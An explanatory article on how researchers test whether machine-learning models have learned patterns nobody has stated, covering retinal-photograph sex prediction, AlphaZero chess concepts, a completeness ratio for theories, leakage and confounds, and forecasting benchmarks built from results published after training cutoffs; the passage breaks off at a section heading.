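# Testing whether a model knows regularities its trainers have never articulated

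## What an unstated regularity is and what would show that a model knows it

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers choose a flexible mathematical function and run an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit the data. The result is a model. Many of the most successful models in science are neural networks, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits with advances in fields including protein-structure prediction, weather forecasting and medical imaging. Nobody writes the rules such a network uses to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Whatever regularities it uses are spread over many parameters, and inspecting them one at a time generally reveals nothing with a scientific meaning.

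A model can therefore learn an unstated regularity, which is a real pattern that no person has ever written down. Testing for this is difficult because a test needs an answer key. An examiner checking whether a model has learned Ohm's law can look the law up, but an unstated regularity has no written version to check against. These cases are the interesting ones because the model would have learned something its makers had not yet worked out.

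Researchers usually get around this problem by grading the consequences of a pattern instead of the pattern itself. When researchers built a model that predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, eye doctors could not say which features of the photograph indicated sex, but every prediction could be checked against the patients' records. This kind of grading shows that the model gets cases right, but not whether it does so because of an unstated regularity. The answer to that depends on what "unstated" and "knows" mean.

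### Three senses of "never articulated"

Sometimes calling a regularity unstated means only that it is absent from the text a model trained on. Someone may have written it in a notebook, or published it after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing is supposed to have entered its training data. But absence is hard to establish. The mathematicians behind First Proof, a set of research questions for AI systems, tried their questions on language models beforehand to make sure that no answers were in the training data. Scientific American reported that an online solution to one of them soon surfaced anyway. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist on the team, had contributed the problem and had overlooked a partial proof on an archived copy of his own website.

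Experts use other patterns that they cannot put into words. In the classic account, *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) pointed out that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or quite a wrong idea, and still ride. Similarly, a medical student can learn a list of symptoms from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside, and a specialist in insects needs years of practice to classify new specimens. Polanyi thought such knowledge could be at least partly uncovered, since motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but his point was that people had the skill before anyone studied it.

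Some patterns are unknown to everyone, skilled or not. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes how researchers found and described one. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita studied people repeatedly playing a game whose theoretically correct strategy is a complicated random mixture of moves. An established theory of how players learn captured only about 30% of what was predictable in their choices, and machine-learning models did much better. The researchers examined which inputs most affected those models' predictions and found that players sorted the moves into two classes and, within each class, tended not to repeat themselves. After the researchers added this habit to the theory, it predicted as well as the best algorithm.

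Strictly speaking, only tacit and unknown patterns are unstated regularities. Evaluators often substitute facts that are merely missing from the training text, because they can arrange this by withholding a document or waiting for a new one, whereas they cannot produce on demand a pattern that nobody has noticed.

### Predicting, representing and stating

"Knows" is also ambiguous: it can mean that a model predicts as if it had the pattern, that it represents the pattern somewhere in its internal activity, or that it can state the pattern. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, as psychologists showed in people long before anyone asked about networks. In an experiment that Polanyi recounts, Lazarus and McCleary showed subjects nonsense syllables very briefly and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated a shock at the right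 syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they picked the wrong ones. The experimenters could check both the anticipation and the answers because they had chosen the shock syllables themselves.

Prediction is the easiest of the three to test. The evaluator withholds some results from the model (held-out results) and uses them only for grading. The model's score has to beat a baseline, the score of a simple method such as always giving the average. For yes-or-no questions, the common measure is AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a forecaster who halved every probability would keep the same score. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster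 gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

A model's high accuracy on the task it was trained for can mislead us about which pattern it has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets moving under Newton's laws and trained a network to predict the orbits, which it did accurately even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet. A network that had Newton's law in any usable form should have needed few examples, but this one's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its outputs, they found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the slice of data they used.

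Vafa and colleagues built a general test from this. They repeatedly fit the model to small artificial datasets that obey a suspected law, then check its predictions on new inputs. Inputs that the law makes equivalent should get the same prediction, and inputs that it makes different should usually get different ones. Both checks are necessary, because a model that always gave the same answer would pass the first. The test is demanding, but a researcher has to supply the law before building the datasets, so it can confirm only regularities that someone already suspects.

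Testing a claim about what a model represents requires examining its internal activity. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property from that activity. For instance, a probe can read the position of the pieces from a network that has learned to continue games of Othello. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Vafa and colleagues observe that when a probe can read many different properties from the same activity, its success does not show which of them drives the output. A sparse autoencoder is better suited to finding a pattern without a name, because it does not require researchers to choose a property in advance. It splits the model's internal activity into many separate features, few of them active at once, and researchers then have to try to work out what each feature responds to and name it.

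Many scientific networks output a number or a shape without stating the pattern behind it. Language models do produce explanations, but their fluency is a hazard. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that the kind of data scientists usually have is compatible with many different mechanisms, and that language models tend to compress them into a single confident story. McCormick's historical example is miasma, the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up the filth often improved health. The theory was coherent and predicted well, but it was wrong about the mechanism. New evidence that separated smells from microbes settled the matter, which more observations of the same sort would not have done.

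A sensible way to check a stated pattern is to give the statement to someone else and see how well it predicts without the model. Fudenberg and Liang did something close to this in work that Liang summarises. They picked out the games in which an algorithm had predicted people's moves correctly and a standard theory had not, and noticed that players behaved as if they were averse to risk. With risk aversion added, the theory matched the algorithm on the existing data and also predicted well in new games. However, the researchers put the pattern into words themselves. As of September 2025, Liang considered it an open question whether language models could do this step, since their training on existing literature may limit their explanations to what is already known.

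### Where the grade comes from

Testing each of these claims requires a correct answer to grade against (the ground truth), and there are only a few sources for one. The easiest to get is an existing label, such as the sex in a patient's record. But the label may correlate with the clinic's name, the camera's settings or other details, and a model could use those to predict it.

A model is less likely to be recalling a result if it was published after the training cutoff, provided that the developer reports the cutoff correctly and no preprint or conference talk revealed the result before then. A new laboratory test is safer still, because no record of the answer exists when the model makes its prediction. For example, a model could predict that a certain stretch of DNA will switch a gene on, and a biologist could then build the stretch and measure its effect. Such tests take months and may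 yield only a handful of answers.

Testers can also invent a hidden rule, as the psychologists did with their shock syllables. Because they know the rule exactly, they can grade a model's statement of it as well as its predictions. But success in an invented world is weak evidence of how the model would do in the real one.

Sometimes no correct answer is available, either because the question is unsolved or because no person can judge the model's answer. Evaluators must then rely on indirect signs. Research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to get a model to report its own best judgement without any labels to train it on. The nine cases that follow are in this order, from those with existing labels to those with no available answer.

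### How much a stated rule leaves out

Before crediting a model with something unstated, an evaluator should know how much the stated rule (the best explicit theory, formula or expert judgement for the same task) already covers. A raw error score will not settle this. A theory may predict badly because it misses a regularity, or because the outcome is mostly noise and nothing could predict it better. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, separate the two with a ratio:

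completeness = (naive error − error of stated rule) / (naive error − error of best predictor)

The naive error is the error of a crude baseline, such as random guessing. The best predictor is the most accurate one possible from the same inputs. Suppose the naive error is 100, the stated rule's error is 60 and the best predictor's error is 40. The best predictor removes 60 points of error and the rule removes 40, so the rule is two-thirds complete. The remaining 20 points might reflect an unstated regularity, but they might equally reflect an artefact, such as a quirk of the data collection.

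When many people in a laboratory study have answered each question, a simple lookup table of the average answers predicts nearly as well as possible. Fudenberg and colleagues used such tables on three problems. On the first, predicting the value people put on gambles with two possible outcomes, cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk, had a mean squared error of 68.43, compared with 103.81 for the naive prediction and 65.58 for the lookup table. The theory was therefore 92% complete, which left very little for an unstated regularity to explain. For people's moves in games they had not played before, a standard theory was 97% complete where one move was clearly better than the rest against a random opponent, and 68% complete in two other groups of games.

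In the remaining problem, the researchers asked people to make up strings of eight coin flips that would pass for random, then tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Guessing 50% every time gives an error of 0.25. The better of two published theories, according to which people switch too often between heads and tails, reduced the error to 0.2492. The lookup table, which consisted of 128 averages, one for each possible sequence of the first seven flips, reduced it to 0.2441. These differences are tiny, but they mean the theory was only 14% complete and missed most of the predictable structure in the made-up flips. The table predicted as well as could be expected, but it contained no statement of the regularities behind its predictions. Some of the structure the theory missed was simple, since a table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59% of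 the possible improvement.

Outside the laboratory, the same question rarely comes up often enough to build a lookup table, so researchers use a machine-learning model as the best predictor. Fudenberg and colleagues note that this gives only an upper bound on completeness. If the true limit in the worked example were 30 but the model had reached only 40, the rule's real completeness would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, while the evaluator would have calculated 67%. The figure also applies only to one set of inputs and one dataset, so adding a new measurement may make a complete theory incomplete.

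A high score is also ambiguous, because a theory flexible enough to fit anything will score high on any data. Liang reports a check in which researchers fitted prospect theory to randomly generated patterns of behaviour. On a scale where 0 means that a theory can fit any pattern and 1 means that it fits no better than a crude baseline, prospect theory scored 0.28 for two-outcome gambles, so much of its 92% score may come from its flexibility. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) addresses this by averaging a theory's performance over all the predictions it permits, instead of scoring only the best-fitting version.

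A machine's predictive advantage over a stated rule warrants the same suspicion. In a comparison by Andrews and colleagues that Liang also describes, black-box algorithms beat economic models of risk when the training and test data came from the same source, but did worse when the sources differed. Some of what the algorithms had learned was evidently specific to the training dataset.

### Four rival explanations

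Leakage is the most common way for a model to look as if it had discovered something. It occurs when the answer, or a strong hint of it, reaches the model through its training data or the question. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list kept by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Some of the errors are elementary, such as having no separate test data, but others are easy to miss. In studies that predicted civil wars, researchers had filled in missing values using training and test data together, or had used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. A language model's training data may include most of the public internet, so its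 recall can be mistaken for reasoning.

A confound is a third factor that makes a false pattern look real. To show how easily this happens, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ordinary image networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid beer and which avoid refried beans, and got AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.63. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks were relying on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic, and when the researchers tried to remove one cue, the networks picked up another. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites more serious cases, including models that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it and a study in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly. Confounds are especially hard to rule out when testing for regularities that nobody has articulated.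 The beer result is suspicious because people doubt that a knee could show such a thing, but nobody has a reliable sense of what is plausible for a truly unknown pattern.

When someone has made many attempts, a success may well be due to chance. If a worthless pattern has a 5% chance of passing a test, then among 100 independent worthless patterns about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. A reader who sees only the pattern that passed can't tell whether it did so by chance. The remedy is to fix the list of attempts beforehand and publish all of them. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, fixes the set of problems in advance for its tests on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and reports the results for every one.

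Finally, the regularity may be one that people have already stated, or could state in a line, but that the evaluator didn't try. In 2018 DeVries and colleagues published a network with six hidden layers and 13,451 adjustable parameters that predicted where an earthquake's aftershocks would fall. Mignan and Broccardo then obtained similar results with a single artificial neuron, as *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019) recounts. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a study of weekly earthquake numbers in Central Asia, a network beat a simple linear formula, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the formula a separate constant for each square of the map.

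## A model that tells sex from a photograph of the retina

The first case is a model that predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The photograph shows the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels that branch out from it, and the macula, which handles detailed vision and has the fovea at its centre. Ophthalmologists have studied these structures since the mid-1800s without suspecting that they differ in ways that reveal a patient's sex.

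The discovery was a by-product of research on heart disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict age, blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors, including sex. The patients came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The AUROC for sex was 0.97 on new patients from each source. For smoking, it was only 0.71.

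The British volunteers were mostly white and not diabetic, and their study used one model of camera. Most of the American patients were Hispanic and diabetic, and their clinics used several camera models. A single confound is therefore unlikely to have predicted sex in both groups. But the network trained on both, so it could in principle have learned a separate shortcut for each.

### Replications

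Two years after publication, a letter by Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated the result and that Google had not shared the model. Ophthalmologists were speculating about what it had picked up, and one half-serious suggestion was traces of mascara. The letter then reported a replication of its own. A network trained on UK Biobank photographs got the sex right 82.9% of the time. (This is plain accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.97.)

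Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model on 173,819 photographs of 84,743 UK Biobank participants, using a Google service that requires no coding. The model reached an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on people photographed later in the same study. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs taken with a different camera at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. In the Moorfields set, accuracy was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% for eyes with a diseased one, although disease was no more common in one sex than in the other.

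That difference is evidence against the mascara theory, since a damaged fovea should not matter to a network using eyelashes. The network was right 77.0% of the time even on photographs that specialists had rejected because the main structures were not clear enough. Korot and colleagues think it was using variations in brightness too subtle for people to notice, but some of the signal could also have come from outside the anatomy.

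Further replications have made it less likely that the result comes from a flaw in one dataset. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports that Kim and colleagues reached 0.96 on photographs from a South Korean hospital, though they did not test their model on photographs from elsewhere. In September 2026 *The German National Cohort* reported that basic networks trained on a large new German collection performed about as well as earlier networks.

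### Putting the difference into words

To find out where in the photograph the information was, Poplin's team trained smaller networks that produce a heat map of the regions they weight most. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc. But a heat map gives only a location, so the relevant feature could be the disc's size, shape or colour, or the vessels that cross it.

Takehiro Yamashita's group at Kagoshima University in Japan started instead with features that eye doctors could already measure, such as how oval the optic disc is, the angles at which the main vessels leave it, and the colour of the surrounding retina. A simple statistical formula combining these features predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.78. An earlier imaging study had found that women's eyeballs are shaped more like a rugby ball, which brings the upper and lower vessels closer together, and other scans had suggested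 sex differences in the thickness of the retina. People had therefore described some relevant differences, but had not reported that an ordinary photograph contained enough of them to identify a patient's sex.

With 0.5 as the score for guessing, the completeness measure from the previous section gives:

(0.78 − 0.5) / (0.97 − 0.5) ≈ 0.60

By this calculation, the named features account for about 60% of what the network could predict. This figure is only illustrative because the two scores come from different groups of people. Yamashita's formula used 111 photographs of Japanese adults with an average age of about 26, while Poplin's patients were mostly middle-aged or older and lived in Britain and the United States. If the difference between the sexes changes with age, the formula and the network were tested on different tasks. Completeness also depends on the choice of network, and rises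 to 65% with Korot's 0.93 as the benchmark. A proper estimate would require running the formula and the network on the same photographs.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to get the features from a network instead of from clinical knowledge. They first trained one on photographs of healthy eyes only, so that it couldn't exploit diseases that are more common in one sex. It was a weak network, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets, because it had only 3,306 training photographs compared with Poplin's 1.8 million. A control network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. (Measured against the 0.73, Yamashita's formula would be 122% complete, which shows how misleading the ratio is when the benchmark network is poor.)

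The researchers then looked for clues in the network using heat maps, which highlighted the optic disc and the vessels. They also used an algorithm that gradually alters a photograph to strengthen the network's "male" or "female" output. The "male" versions had extra tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper edge around the disc. The team wrote down 14 specific hypotheses based on these pictures, including that men's vessels have more branches.

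The team then measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs without using the network, and nine differed between the sexes in the predicted direction. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five of the differences remained after a statistical correction for testing several features at once. Men's retinal vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

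The difference between men and women in the number of branches fell from 1.07 standard deviations (an effect size, written d, of 1.07) in the first round of measurements to 0.27 in the second. The difference in the size of the optic disc fell from 0.71 to 0.12, which was not significant. The five effects that remained were all small, between 0.19 and 0.30. If a measurement follows a bell curve in both sexes, an effect of 0.30 gives an AUROC of about 0.58 on its own.

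This procedure shows that men's and women's retinas differ in these ways, but not that the network relies on the differences. Testing that requires changing the picture and seeing whether the prediction changes. Dieck and colleagues did a coarse version of this test by sliding grey squares over 120 photographs. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the prediction in 80% of them, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half.

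They also rejected the hypothesis that their network relied on a visible patchwork in women's retinas. Such a patchwork might arise because women's cells normally switch off one of their two X chromosomes at random. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so should lack the patchwork. If the network relied on this pattern, it should not have classified their eyes as female, but it classified 33 of 36 photographs as female.

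The most recent papers have added to the list of features without completing it. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, use a formula with 42 measurements, 36 of them of colour. They report that women's discs are more oval, their vessels are closer to the fovea and the area around the disc is greener. In people over 40 the formula scores 80.4%, which they call accuracy, though their method section describes it as an AUROC. On the same rough scale as before, that score would make the named features 65% complete. They acknowledge that their measurements may not fully capture the difference between the sexes.

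Dieck's team evened out colour differences in their photographs and their network still reached 82.9%, so colour cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the signal may be the size of the eye, since men's eyes tend to be longer. The Kagoshima group found in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) that, in both sexes, longer eyes had retinas with more "masculine" measurements. Size does not explain everything either. In May 2026 *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reported that women's retinas are thinner at the macula even after adjusting for the length of the eye. That difference could be a source of the remaining signal, although a flat photograph does not measure thickness directly.

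The features that indicate sex may be different in diseased eyes. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) matched men and women with diabetic eye damage for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity, and the network predicted sex with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outlying vessels in men. In healthy eyes, they had highlighted much the same regions in both sexes. The researchers could not say which features in those regions the network was using.

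### Teaching people as a test

Delavari's 2023 study then tested whether people could use the five features. Twenty-six ophthalmologists looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation of the features and 50 practice pairs with the answers given, they scored 65.9% on a second test without feedback.

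The effect size of this improvement was 2.63, which is very large by the standards of psychology, because the participants' scores were so close together that a gain of 14 percentage points was large compared with the typical difference between two doctors. Their improved score of 65.9% was still modest. AUROC measures how often the man's eye is correctly picked from a random pair, so this score corresponds to an AUROC of 0.66. That is similar to the small network that had suggested the features, and about a third of the way from guessing to Poplin's 0.97.

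Clinical experience made no difference. A group of 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs improved from 52.0% to 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues compare this to a study of sexing day-old chicks, which supposedly takes years to learn. Beginners in that study did as well as professionals once researchers had identified the distinguishing feature and explained it.

Lessons like this one are a way to check a stated pattern without the model, because people who improve on new cases have learned something real about the images. This study, however, had no comparison group that practised on the 50 pairs without hearing about the features, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. A successful lesson also would not rule out a confound. If one clinic photographed mostly men and its camera made darker pictures, people could learn to look for dark pictures just as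 a network could.

When people fail to apply a rule they were taught, it is also hard to tell why. Dieck and colleagues found that the angle between certain vessels correlates with sex, and they built an online quiz that taught people to judge it. The 210 people who completed the quiz averaged only 54%, although the best scored around 70%. The angle may be a weak predictor of sex, or people may be bad at judging it by eye. Using a simple formula to predict sex from the measured angle would distinguish between these explanations, because nobody would have to judge the angle by eye.

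Researchers have tried the same kind of test in chess with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays better than any person. It learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many familiar human ideas represented in its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas that people did not have.

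AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and one it considered worse, and recorded the network's internal activity at each step as lists of numbers, z⁺ and z⁻. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a score throughout:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

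Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so v describes something fairly compact, which the researchers call a concept. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Many such lists of weights would be useless, so the team filtered them. They kept a concept only if another network improved at the relevant kind of position after training on examples of it. It also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in grandmasters' games. The second requirement is a fairly weak test of novelty, since a player may understand an idea that rarely appears in a sample of recorded games.

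Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles built from the concepts. They tried some unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles across the three phases, so the smallest gain was probably a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

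All four grandmasters improved, but there was no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. A move also counted as correct if it was the one AlphaZero would play, so the scores measure how often the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero. The reason to think that agreeing more often makes them better players is that AlphaZero is so strong. A guess about a retina, by contrast, can be checked against the patient's record.

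The chess concepts also remained largely unstated. In one puzzle, most players would press the attack on a weakened king with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters had to learn from examples, much as Polanyi's medical students learned at the bedside. By contrast, Delavari's five features are explicit enough that another laboratory could measure them in its own photographs.

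## Benchmarks built from results published after training

Evaluators often test a language model on findings published after its training cutoff, because it may have memorized earlier ones. They describe a new study to the model, leaving out the result, and ask what the researchers found.

To make sure that its papers were really new, the team behind *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of biomedical tasks, dated each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere and had to discard 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. It is no substitute to use an old paper and tell the model to ignore whatever it learned later, since models go on using the later knowledge. (Training a model only on old text would work, and a later section covers attempts to do so.)

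Evaluators also have to choose the form of the question, and this choice has a large effect on how capable the models look.

### Choosing between two abstracts

An early test of this kind is BrainBench, which Luo, Rechardt and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. The task was to pick the real abstract from a pair. The real ones were 200 abstracts published in the Journal of Neuroscience in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each with a different result, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". They kept the background and methods the same, and the altered abstract still had to make sense.

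The researchers did not ask the models which abstract they preferred. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a measure of how surprising the model finds a whole passage of t tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

If a model gave every token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2. The abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. The two versions share most of their words, so the comparison depends on the altered words and on how well the rest of the abstract fits them.

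Fifteen models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Counting only the answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on the question raised the human average to 66.2%. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are now several generations old. Those with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

To check for memorisation, the researchers compared each passage's perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the text, with how much the file-compression program zlib could shrink it. A passage that a model predicts well but zlib cannot shrink much has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for models with known training data, the check gave much the same results for scientific articles in that data as for articles outside it. The check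 can evidently detect a speech that appears many times in the training data, but not an abstract that appears once.

Two other results are better evidence against memorisation. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers were more likely to have had a preprint in the training data. A small model trained from scratch only on older papers also beat the experts.

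### Small models and reversed text

The small models used the GPT-2 design, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) compares several variants, including one trained only on neuroscience papers, with a vocabulary built from them. The training text dated from 2002 to 2022 and contained 1.3 billion tokens, far fewer than commercial models are trained on.

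In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) then reversed all of this text letter by letter, so that "brain" became "niarb", and trained new models on it. They tested these models on BrainBench with the abstracts also reversed. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, matched the human experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them. The reversed-text models did about as well as models trained on normal text.

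Some of the team later found errors in this study. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that a perfect model would have the same perplexity on a text in either direction, because the probability of a whole text is the same whichever end one starts from. For two words, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B). The reversed-text study found higher perplexities for backward models, but it used a different vocabulary for the reversed text and left out a marker for where each text begins, so it was not comparing the same sequences. With these errors corrected, forward models still had slightly lower perplexities, but the two kinds of model again performed similarly on BrainBench.

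These follow-ups suggest that the statistics of twenty years of neuroscience papers are enough for a model to beat neuroscientists on this test, without general knowledge or anything like human reading. Nobody may ever have written those statistics down, so they could count as an unstated regularity in what neuroscientists publish. They may or may not also reflect a regularity of the brain.

### Asking for the result itself

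The models did much worse on *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It has 405 questions about experiments in 33 subfields of physics, biology and chemistry, all from papers that first appeared after March 2025. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 32% require a free-form answer, and the rest require a number within a range that experts considered acceptable. Fifteen models without web access scored between 14% and 26%, and experts answering questions in their own fields scored about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would score up to 13% on average, so the weakest models were barely above that.

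The researchers tested the effect of format by asking the same multiple-choice questions again without the options. Accuracy fell for essentially every family of models, and questions requiring a number were the hardest. Some of the models' success on BrainBench therefore probably comes from recognising the right answer when it is shown to them.

The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. They averaged 20% overall, so at most about a fifth of the questions can have been in the top group. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. They did better on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable, so some questions were easier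 for the models, but the models' own ratings didn't identify them.

On BrainBench, by contrast, every model was more accurate when it was more confident. The two results may be compatible, because BrainBench calculated confidence from the gap between the two perplexities, while SciPredict asked models to state a number. A model's probabilities can contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence omits. The models and questions also differed, so this might not be the reason. Computing both kinds of confidence for the same model on the same questions would test the explanation.

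On Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard in April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was first with 25.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 23.1%. The newest models listed date from late 2025, so the leaderboard doesn't indicate how models from late 2026 would do.

### Whether, how and when

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents CUSP, a benchmark covering 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, drawn from Nature, Science, Cell and lists of prominent AI papers. CUSP includes up to four kinds of question about each advance: whether it would happen by a given date, which of four approaches would make it possible, how one might achieve it, and when it would appear.

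GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of August 2025, chose the right approach 79.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time.

One example concerns opioids. Morphine and fentanyl relieve pain by acting on a protein called the mu opioid receptor, but they also slow breathing. When the receptor is active, a partner protein inside the cell exchanges one small molecule for another, GTP, and this exchange can also run in reverse. A paper from December 2025 described drugs that promote the release of GTP more than its binding. In mice, low doses of such a drug strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

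When asked whether a method would show this by December 2025, GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such a new and narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. It answered yes to an altered claim, that a method would show the preference for GTP release *without* any improvement in pain relief, but the correct answer was no. It also chose the wrong approach from four options, picking drugs that activate the receptor only weakly. It predicted that the discovery would come in November 2029, 47 months late. CUSP scores dates as e^(−0.1 × months of error), so this prediction scored 0.009 out of 1.

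GPT-5.4's reason for its first answer was sensible, because most specific findings one could describe will not appear by any given month. But the original questions in CUSP all describe advances that did happen, so a forecaster who uses realistic base rates will get them wrong. The answer key for the altered claims is also open to doubt. The published study found that the drugs improved pain relief, but another study could still find a drug with the same preference and no such benefit.

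Wu and colleagues calculate the models' scores by averaging accuracy on the original and altered versions of the claims, to cancel out any general tendency to say yes or no. If the two versions count equally, always answering no scores exactly 50%, so GPT-5.4 was no better than chance. Wu and colleagues also point out that always answering no would have scored 57%, because 3,656 of the 6,411 yes-or-no questions are altered claims, for which the correct answer is no. That figure is accuracy across all the questions, so it is misleading to compare it with GPT-5.4's averaged score and say that the model did worse than a trivial rule.

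The questions could be answered to some extent. People given the same background documents as GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But these people took the test after the events, and may have half-remembered some that they did not recognise.

Open-ended questions, unlike multiple choice, may have many good answers, but the published paper contains only one. A language model judge gave GPT-5.4's proposals 3.3 out of 10 for alignment with the real advance, though it generally rated the models' proposals higher for feasibility. *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, has models write the abstract of a future paper from its authors' publication histories and the main works it cites. GPT-5's abstracts averaged about 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones. When the researchers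 simulated a year of AI research this way, the generated papers covered a narrower range of ideas than the real ones.

Vague answers can also score higher than they should, because a prediction such as "researchers will work on making models more efficient" is sure to match some later paper. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), the model whose forecasts most often matched later papers also made broader forecasts.

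### Why scores barely change at the cutoff

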